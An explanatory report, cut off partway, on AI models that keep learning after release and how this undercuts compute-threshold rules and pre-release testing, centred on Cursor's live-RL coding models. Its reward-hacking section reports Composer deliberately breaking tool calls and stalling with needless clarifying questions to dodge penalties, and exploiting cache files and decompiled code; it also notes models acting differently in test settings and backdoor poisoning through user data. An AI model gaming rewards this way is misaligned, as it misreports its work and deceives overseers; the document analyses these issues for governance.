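# AI systems that keep learning after release, and rules built on the training run

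## Why rules on AI were attached to the training run

The behaviour of a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in a long computation called a training run. They then usually stop changing them, test the model and release it. The public uses a frozen model, whose weights stay the same however many people talk to it.

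Under most rules for advanced AI, the amount of computation in the training run determines which models are covered, and tests on the finished model inform the developer's safeguards. Continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring knowledge or skill over time, complicates both steps when it happens after release. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) called continual learning a hurdle that AI tools had yet to overcome, since a finished product did not typically learn from its users.

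### How a model is made and used

Developers first collect text, images and code, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can process. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples. A language model mostly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

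Post-training adapts the base model to its intended use. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers (a form of fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, then build a system around it. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components.

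Inference means running the trained model. The computer uses the model's weights to turn an input into an output, such as an answer or a few lines of code, but normally does not change the weights. Even if a user corrects the same mistake a hundred times, the next conversation will start from the same weights as the first.

Developers update a released model by collecting feedback, fine-tuning a new version, testing it and replacing the old one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Evaluators depend on the freezing because their findings about a fixed model hold until the next version.

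### The case for counting computation

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the calculation with one Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. That is about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would need roughly a year to reach 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used 10²⁶ as its threshold for reporting duties. The European Union chose 10²⁵.

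A regulator can find out early, and with little effort, how much computation a training run will use. Developers plan large runs in detail because the machines are expensive, so they know the approximate total before they start. Lawmakers can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the model's weights against theft. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the figure from its own records, without seeing the developer's code or data.

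A threshold on training computation is useful only if the amount of computation is related to danger. Heim and Koessler relied on scaling laws for this link, the observed regularity that a model's prediction error falls as developers use more computation to train it. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm. This also makes a threshold hard to evade, because a developer who cuts computation to stay below it will, with the same methods, end up with a weaker model.

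Cost was another argument for basing rules on the training run. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for one of 10²⁶, assuming low rental prices and excluding staff and experiments. Because runs that large are so expensive, a threshold at that level exempts universities and small firms.

Testing a model's abilities directly would track danger better than measuring its training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, explains why such tests could not simply replace a compute threshold. They have no common standard, outsiders struggle to verify them, and developers can train for the ones they know. It is also far harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one, and the results come only after the developer has spent the money on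 training. The article, like Heim and Koessler, supports using the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer evaluation, which should then inform the safeguards.

The hardware used for training also strengthened the case for attaching rules to the training run. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and a few companies control key steps in making them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts. Facilities of that size need permits, cooling and a large power supply, and most are hard to hide.

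The argument is weakest on what happens after pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the count, although they accepted that it could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. They gave three reasons. Scaling laws described only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually required about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model so often that re-measuring every version would be extremely burdensome, so they proposed periodically re-testing the improved versions instead.

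Those were reasonable grounds in 2024. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A model that learned daily from its users would also be improving after pre-training, and a count of pre-training computation would leave that learning out.

### Four places to store a lesson

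An AI system can learn without new weights. Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant that her company has stopped using a software library. The assistant can keep the remark in its context, the text the model reads before it produces each reply. The effect is immediate but lasts only as long as the session. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also notes that performance can drop sharply as a context grows. Some systems store the same history in the model's internal numerical form, which is faster to use but much harder for a person to inspect.

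The assistant can also write a note to an external memory, such as a database, and fetch it in later sessions. Engineers can read, correct or delete each entry. Such a memory may hold skills as well as facts. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Voyager, an agent that writes working code and stores it for reuse.

Storing the lesson in an adapter requires training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer attaches to a frozen model. In LoRA, the common kind, a large table of weights W stays unchanged, and the computation uses W + BA, where B and A are narrow tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of width 8, training sets about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) treats the adapter as a memory unit that plugs into the model but has difficulty reproducing a stored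 text faithfully.

Finally, training can alter the main weights. The system then doesn't have to look anything up, and the lesson may carry over to similar cases. But the lesson is spread across numbers that also encode everything else. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that an edit to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it. A developer can return to a saved checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment, but loses everything the model has learned since.

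If the model is what was tested, a longer context or a larger database doesn't change it, but a change to its main weights makes it a different model. Adding an adapter also counts as changing the weights, because although the original file stays the same, every answer comes from the old and new weights together. A test of the model without the adapter doesn't cover that combination. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also draws its line at the weights. If a database supplies harmful material, someone can delete the document, but there is no reliable method for removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

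The line is less clear when evaluators test the whole system. An agent with a year of notes and saved skills may complete tasks it failed with an empty memory. Evaluators who test only the model, or the system on its first day, can miss such gains. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes judging memory by whether it improves later actions. Changes to weights still deserve separate treatment because they normally require training, which compute thresholds count.

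### Continual learning and online learning

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge or skills over time without retraining from scratch or losing what the model learned before. In the classical version, which Hou and colleagues formalize, tasks arrive one after another. At task *k*, the learner must keep its total expected error on tasks 1 to *k* low, with little or no access to data from the earlier tasks. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which adjustments that help with the new task damage performance on the old ones.

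Continual learning, under this definition, does not require live users, and classical research assumed a dedicated training stage that ended before deployment. In online learning, the model updates from data as they arrive, here from actual use. A firm that retrains its model every quarter on new documents while working to preserve old skills practises continual learning offline. A spam filter that adjusts to each day's messages and gradually stops recognising last year's spam learns online but fails at continual learning. A coding model that updates from accepted and rejected suggestions while keeping its earlier abilities does both, and this combination causes the most trouble for rules that rely on a test before release.

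Researchers use the term "continual learning" differently. *Panini* (2026) includes even learning from the context, alongside test-time training, in which a model adapts its weights during inference. Hou and colleagues judge learning at the time of use by whether anything persists. A model may answer a question better by reasoning for longer, but by this test it has not learned if the system is the same afterwards.

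Forgetting also matters for safety. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so later training can weaken it. Hou and colleagues cite some experimental support for this. On the TRACE benchmark, training on a series of new tasks weakened safety behaviour as well as general ability. They also cite evidence that RL on a model's own attempts disturbs earlier behaviour less than fine-tuning on outside examples, so the damage depends a good deal on the method.

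### Early doubts about the dividing line

Safety researchers were arguing about the boundary between training and use before governments wrote compute thresholds into their rules. Richard Ngo's *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued for separating claims about the process that produces an AI system from claims about the system itself. Ngo assumes by default that developers score the system's behaviour during training and stop at deployment, when people give it commands in ordinary language. The distinction helps, for example, to separate two reasons an AI system might seek resources. Training may have instilled that as a goal, or the system may work out during use that resources would help with some other goal.

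A commenter on the post doubted that the boundary between training and use was so sharp. KataGo, to the commenter's knowledge the strongest program for the board game Go, was in productive use while still in training. The commenter thought future agents would probably learn online too, or keep static weights and write things down to remember them, because either would be so useful. Ngo agreed that there would be no sharp line but thought the distinction was still underrated. One reason was that early general AI systems would probably acquire their intelligence and most of their goals before anyone gave them real-world tasks, so supervision during use would add comparatively little.

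That estimate matters because a test before release remains a fair guide for some time if learning in use adds little, but soon describes an earlier version of the system if it adds a lot. KataGo does not settle how much learning in use adds, since a program can train in one place while its users run a saved version in another.

In 2022, commenters on the forum broke the two phases down into properties that usually occur together. During training, the weights change, mistakes do little harm because the model works in isolation or nobody relies on its output, and the data are fixed or at least change in known ways. During deployment, the weights stay fixed, mistakes can do serious harm, and inputs may shift in unforeseen ways. Each of these properties has exceptions. A robot can break expensive equipment while it trains. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that used the web to answer questions, did not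 train in isolation. An RL agent reaches new situations as its skill grows, so its data change during training, and a company may start to rely on a model internally before training has finished. Testing mixes the two phases, because evaluators hold the weights fixed, as in deployment, but arrange for failures to be harmless, as in training.

Different rules depend on different properties. A requirement to train in isolation addresses the harm a failure could cause, while a certificate for a tested model relies on the weights staying the same after the test.

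### Three assumptions

Rules built on the training run rest on three assumptions, which can fail separately. If a company retrained its model every night on a fully declared cluster, inspectors could see all the training, but users would have an untested model. Another company could use its serving machines to generate training data for next year's model while its users kept the current model, which was frozen and tested.

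**Users get the model that was tested.** The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a government institute that receives a model, tests it and writes a report. The report is useful because the developer releases the same model. If the weights keep changing after release, the report gradually stops describing the model people are using.

**The machines used to train a model differ from those used to serve it.** *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes training as a large amount of computation in a short period inside one closed system, usually a supercomputer. Each user's request runs on a copy of the model that may sit on separate hardware, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. If this is right, inspectors could concentrate on a few large training sites. But size alone never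 separated training from serving, because serving a popular model also takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres, and older company estimates already put inference at 60 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work.

**Outsiders can detect large training runs.** A developer can declare a planned run, and a cloud provider can confirm the chip-hours. Most large data centres are visible in satellite images, but to learn what the machines inside are doing, inspectors need the owner's records or measurements that can tell training from inference. Inspectors should be able to spot a run that occupies a whole cluster for months in such records, but they may miss thousands of small updates mixed in with ordinary service to users.

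## Cursor: a coding model retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, made by Anysphere, a company usually called Cursor too. The company says that more than a million people use the editor every day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026). It has trained two models on how users respond to them: Tab, which suggests the next small edit, and Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. It has released new versions of both several times a day, making Cursor the clearest commercial example of models that learn from use.

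### Tab: learning when to say nothing

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. If the prediction seems likely enough, Tab shows it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025. These requests gave Cursor a large record of which suggestions programmers accepted or rejected. Jackson et al. wrote that most other developers of language models trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released a new model every few months.

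Cursor wanted to use the record to make Tab interrupt less. Sometimes nobody can guess the next edit from the code alone, and a wrong guess distracts the user. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub's rival product, Copilot, used a separate filter to deal with this. The filter combined 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor chose instead to change Tab itself so that it would not produce the poor suggestions.

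It did this with reinforcement learning and a simple scoring rule. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average score for showing a suggestion is above zero only when *p*, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance scores 0.15 on average and one with a 10 per cent chance scores −0.15, so the model does better by showing the first and withholding the second. The same method works for any threshold *t*, with a score of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection. The model only has to learn which behaviour scores higher, so it doesn't need to be trained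 to state *p*. Cursor's actual rule also took account of the length of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

To learn from these scores, Cursor used a policy gradient method, which estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the average score. The estimate relies on this formula:

gradient of the average score = average of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*) ]

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does, *R* is the resulting score, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model's current weights assign to doing it. The average must be over actions that the current weights produce. Logs from live use meet this condition for only one step, because the step changes the weights. The logged suggestions then belong to the previous version and provide little information about suggestions that only the new version would make. To get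 new on-policy data, which is data produced by the version being trained, Cursor has to give the new version to users and see how they respond. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

This reverses the usual order, in which release comes after training. For Tab, each training step after the first depended on a release.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70. The tool became less distracting for programmers, but the figures don't show that Tab had learned to write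 code it could not write before.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent, reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's research team made the March 2026 version. The team started from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot had made freely available, and trained it further on code. The team then trained the model with RL on a large set of tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

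Simulation works well for code because one computer can imitate another very closely, but the person directing the agent is harder to imitate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues therefore added a stage of training on actual users, which they call real-time RL (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

A cycle begins with people using the current checkpoint while software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes) from these interactions into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through automatic test suites to check that it has not become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the version to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release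 four or five versions a day.

Jackson and colleagues name only one test suite, CursorBench, which draws its tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public tests. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the median task description is only 390 characters long, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used public benchmark. CursorBench also scores code quality, efficiency and the agent's behaviour towards the user.

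Cursor measured the effect of live training on Composer 1.5, the version before Composer 2, in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, starting rates or length of time, so readers cannot tell how many training cycles these gains took. The first two measures may also be close to what Cursor was training for. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that, in training, the company looks for signals that a user was happy or sad about what the model produced.

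Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that live training is inefficient because each step needs a great deal of data and chips stand idle while the data come in. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, noted that in a simulation the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the algorithm can compare the attempts. With a live user, the model gets one attempt, and the customer suffers if it goes badly. Live training also cannot produce a good model from scratch, because people would not use a bad one and so would give no feedback. Dzhulgakov called live training the cherry on top, and Cassano hoped it would one day play a larger part.

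The evidence suggests that in early 2026, retraining on users improved Composer by a few per cent beyond what it had gained from ordinary training. Testing one checkpoint would therefore probably have given a fair idea of how well the next day's model could code, but not necessarily of how it would behave in other ways.

### Two ways of gaming the reward

In RL, a model sometimes learns to raise its score without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model rewarded for simple code may learn to split its code into pointlessly small functions. Jackson and colleagues consider the problem especially serious in live training, because the model can exploit a flaw at any stage between the user's screen and the final reward.

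Jackson and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid calls, so they counted neither for nor against the model. Composer learned to make a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues explain the fix but not how Cursor discovered the behavior.

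In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never reached a point where asking another was worse than doing the work. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

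Both cases follow the same scoring logic as Tab, where Cursor deliberately scored making no suggestion as zero so that the model would prefer it to a poor suggestion. In Composer, the model could similarly avoid a negative score by having an example discarded or by not writing an edit. Cursor hadn't intended this, but the model learned to do it whenever a real attempt would probably have scored below zero.

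### Would users catch a model that cheats?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing beyond the benchmark exposes it. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition better.

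That last step assumes that the reward matches what users want, but reward hacking occurs where it does not. The clarifying questions are also weak evidence that users expose cheating. A programmer who receives one unnecessary question cannot know that the model is asking far more such questions than it did last week. Cursor could detect the increase because it tracked the percentage of edits across all users.

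It is also too pessimistic about simulations. During the simulated training of Composer 2, Cursor's researchers saw the model start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal, and they adjusted the rewards in response. The next version cheated in more sophisticated ways, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one exercise, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. It found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found both workarounds with monitoring agents. The company's own monitoring detected much of the unwanted behavior in both live and simulated training.

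Cursor's argument works better for tricks that depend on an artificial setting. Cassano said models can sometimes tell when they are in a fake environment and then try things they would not do in production. A programmer's real project does not usually have the answer hidden in a cache, and the programmer will soon find out if a requested feature is missing.

Other faults take longer to appear. Composer received most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is rarely long enough to discover a security hole or a design that will make the program hard to maintain next year. If the user keeps the flawed edit, it counts as a success by the measure in Cursor's A/B test. In September 2026, Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* announced two Cursor products for faults of this kind: one looks for security flaws in a codebase, and the other monitors changes after release for problems.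 Human programmers make such mistakes too, so the products are not evidence about Composer in particular, but they suggest that Cursor does not expect users to catch every fault when they first react to an edit.

Some harms fall on people who give no feedback. A user who asks for malicious code and receives it may be satisfied. If users dislike refusals, training that rewards user satisfaction will tend to reduce refusals unless the developer corrects for it. Jackson and colleagues report no such effect in Composer and describe no test for it.

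A malicious user could also try to plant a backdoor in the model's weights through the training data. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about language models, compares this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Prompt injection works only if the model has useful access at that moment. With a backdoor, the attacker could wait until some copy of the model gained access to, say, a payment system, and ordinary users would see no problem to report before then.

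The tests before each release can catch some of what users miss, but frequent updates make slow decline a concern. Jackson and colleagues describe the tests as a guard against a version that is worse than the one before. Suppose an ability shrinks by 0.1 per cent with every version, too little for the tests to detect. With a new version every five hours, the ability would be about 13 per cent weaker after a month. Cursor could prevent this by also testing each version against an older, fixed checkpoint.

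The research team designed CursorBench to avoid contamination, in which a model has already seen test material during training. But in 2026 an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase accidentally entered the training data of another model, Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though the size of the advantage is unclear. Cursor left the benchmark out of the announcement, removed the data for future models and began a larger update of the test. This did not involve Composer's live training, but it affected a test that the five-hour cycle relied on.

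### Each version stays frozen for a few hours

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a model ordinarily does not learn while users are talking to it. Strictly speaking, this remains true of each Composer checkpoint. Cursor gathers data and produces a new version centrally, tests it, and then replaces the old one. It has shortened this cycle from the usual months to hours, but the stages remain separate.

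Each version of Cursor's model is a separate set of weights, so the company can save it, record its test results and go back to it if something goes wrong. An investigator could in principle find out which version had produced a piece of harmful code. This makes rules considerably easier to apply than they would be to a model that adjusted itself separately in each conversation, which would leave no series of shared versions.

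Outside testing works less well at this pace. If a government institute took two weeks to examine a checkpoint, Cursor could release 67 more in the meantime. The institute's report would still describe a closely related earlier version, but only Cursor's automatic tests would have covered the version in use. Those tests mostly serve a commercial purpose, checking that the new version is still good at programming. Tests for dangerous abilities could also run automatically if the developer or a regulator chose to include them, though this would not help with tests that need weeks of expert work.

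Jackson and colleagues also say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. If a thousand customers each had their own version, updated daily, there would be far more updates to test than with one shared model updated every five hours.

The interval between updates may grow. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours in the background before they return to the user, which will make feedback rarer but more informative, because the user will judge finished work. If a task takes longer than a training cycle, the model changes before the task ends, so the task's data are no longer on-policy. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out the right settings, but would later have to lengthen it. Cursor's products have since moved toward longer tasks. In September 2026, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* described a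 coordinating agent that tracks work over months and delegates tasks to thousands of other agents.

### Later models and the practice of frontier laboratories

Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi base, in May 2026. In its announcement, Cursor attributed the improvement to larger-scale training, harder simulated tasks (25 times as many artificial ones as for Composer 2) and written hints at the points where the model had gone wrong. The announcement does not mention live retraining. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents and cost 44 cents a task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for the leader. Composer 2.5 was still in service on 5 November, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) listed a fault in it.

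By then Cursor belonged to a frontier developer. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had fallen behind. The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together and released it in July. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of how developers worked with agents. This model also learned from users, but through a conventional training run before its release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* likewise describes a larger base model and a longer RL run on tasks that take many hours, and doesn't mention updates from live use.

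The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative classes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as following the conventional approach, in which a released model's weights stay frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives good reasons for this. If every piece of feedback altered the model, hostile users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget much of its original training.

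Frontier developers could improve models' memory instead. *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, notes that they already train models to write useful summaries when a context fills up, so that the work can continue. Writing a note for a later session is much the same. The post predicts that this modest form of continual learning will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

Grok 4.20, which xAI released as a public beta in February 2026, may come closer to Cursor's method. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a retailer's blog post, says the model improves every week from real-world use. AIgazine describes a weekly cycle of release, feedback, learning and A/B testing. Both are secondary accounts, and neither makes clear how much of the improvement comes from new weights rather than changes to the surrounding software. Even if it all came from retraining, Cursor's cycle would be more than 30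 times as fast.

### What developers would gain from learning in use

In August 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that notes and memory files will not be enough for a model to learn a job. Patel compares relying on them to giving a series of saxophone students one lesson each and having each student leave written advice for the next. No beginner will play well on the first try, however good the advice. If models must change their weights to learn a job, commercial incentives will change too, and several of Patel's predictions are relevant to how safely developers would behave.

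Patel expects the leader's advantage to grow faster, because the best model attracts the most users and the hardest work, their feedback improves it, and the improvement attracts more users. Cassano's remark that a bad model gets no feedback supports this, since a newcomer with a bad model could not start the process. Cursor's own history gives the theory less support. A million daily users and a fast training loop brought Composer measurable but small gains, and the company then turned to SpaceX for far more computing power. Grok 4.7 still trails Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on CursorBench 4.0, scoring 46.3 per cent against 51.8. Live data may become more valuable as the methods improve, but so far it has not outweighed other advantages.

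Developers would also feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel argues that under continual learning, those four months would be lost learning time, and a competitor with a weaker model could use them to catch up. Cursor faced the same pressure on a small scale with Tab, because it could not take the next training step until it had released the model from the last one. It also had a reason to be careful, since bad suggestions drive customers away. A developer has less of this incentive when its model mainly endangers outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Patel also concludes that regulation should rely on monthly or quarterly inspections instead of a single check before release.

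Customers would find it harder to leave. Patel says that switching is currently easy, because a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. A model that had spent months learning a company's work would be more like an experienced employee, and its provider could charge more for it. Some lock-in is already happening without any change to the weights. Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) criticises providers for returning encrypted reasoning and summaries that only they can read, which prevents a customer from handing a complete session to another company's model. Composer's live training creates little lock-in as long as all customers share one model, but versions for individual organisations would create more.

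Patel therefore expects developers to bargain for data. They may offer discounts to companies that let a model train on their sessions, especially when the work is difficult and valuable, and may withhold their best models from companies that refuse. Large customers would have another advantage, because a chip runs a model efficiently only when it handles many requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400. A big company could generate enough requests for its own constantly updated version, while a single person with a private version might need over a hundred times as much computation for each answer. If so, the first private models that keep learning would belong to large organisations, and outside evaluators would need access to each one separately.

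## Systems that improve from their own output: AlphaGo Zero, SEAL and test-time training

Cursor's models improve from users' reactions to their output, but other systems produce their own training material and need no users. If this kept working, a model could improve a great deal between outside tests. The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2017. Researchers have since tried similar methods on language models, mostly in fields where it is harder to tell whether an answer is good.

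### AlphaGo Zero: a network that imitates its own search

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of Go, and it used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network can choose a move without looking ahead.

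The program plays better when it adds a search. Before each move it explores 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every step of a line it picks the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result the search has found after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for that move, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. The second part is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. As tries accumulate, *Q* matters more. When a line of play reaches a new position, the network estimates the winner, and the program averages that estimate into *Q* for every move along the way. The search recommends the moves it tried most often.

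Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60 per cent and another 10 per cent. The search may find that the first move loses a group of stones six turns later, and so spend most of its tries on the second. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term compares the network's predicted result *v* with the actual result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term is small when the network's probabilities *p* match the search's recommendations *π*. After training, the network gives the better move a higher probability straight away. The next search starts from better guesses, so it can find stronger moves again.

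In each round, the best version of AlphaGo Zero so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Training draws on the latest 500,000 games, and a new version replaces the current best only if it wins more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against it.

Silver and colleagues ran this loop twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The second run used a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75 per cent chance of winning.

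Without its search, the final network was rated only 3,055. Training had therefore transferred some of the search's skill into the weights, but search still added more than 2,000 points to the program's rating.

### Why a win at Go is such a good signal

The rules of Go determine who has won, and AlphaGo Zero can apply them to millions of games with almost no computation. Every game ends because the program stops play after at most 722 moves. The developers wanted the program to win, and the score measures exactly that, so the program cannot raise its score without winning. Because it plays against itself, its opponent is equally strong at every stage of training, which keeps the games informative.

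The rules of Go also help the search, because the program can use them to work out exactly what position each move leads to. A company considering a new pricing policy has no such simulator. It may wait a year for the result and then be unable to separate the policy's effect from everything else that changed. An excellent legal brief may still fail to win the case. Programming is closer to Go, since a computer can run a test suite in seconds, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to check.

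In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped to apply similar techniques to "other structured problems", such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Most office work is much less structured.

### Ord's version for language models

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, calls the two halves of the cycle amplification and distillation. Amplification uses extra computation to get better output from the current model, and distillation trains a model to produce that output directly. Based on the original paper's figures, AlphaGo Zero's longer run went through about 1,160 rounds of this cycle. Ord gives 1,960 because he used the game count from the shorter run, which works out to 196 rounds, and then made a tenfold error in the division.

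For a language model, long reasoning could replace the search. A developer would let a model such as GPT-4o reason at length about many problems, then train a new model to give the same final answers without the intermediate steps. If the new model also reasons at length, it should solve harder problems, and the developer could repeat the process. In a milder version, the developer would use the reasoning model to write high-quality text, proofs and programs, and add the best to the next model's pre-training data.

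Ord says repeated amplification and distillation is arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities, but he is unsure whether it would work. It could plateau quickly. Each new model might need many more weights than the last to learn what the amplified model could do, or each round might take too long. It could also work only in mathematics and programming.

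A loop of this kind uses a great deal of inference, but the developer runs it inside the laboratory as part of training, while the publicly available model stays frozen. Ord worries mainly that a company might greatly improve its best internal model without outsiders knowing, which would leave governments with little warning. He therefore favours rules that require developers to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans.

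### SEAL: a model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method for training a model on material it writes itself, much as students often learn more from their own notes than from rereading a textbook. The model receives new material and writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples and sometimes settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The system then fine-tunes the model using the self-edit.

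SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model with weights *θ* writes a self-edit, and fine-tuning on it produces new weights *θ′*. The updated model then takes a test. In the outer loop, RL trains the model to write more of the kinds of self-edit that improved the test score. So the reward depends on how well the model learns from its self-edits, which don't have to look good to a human reader.

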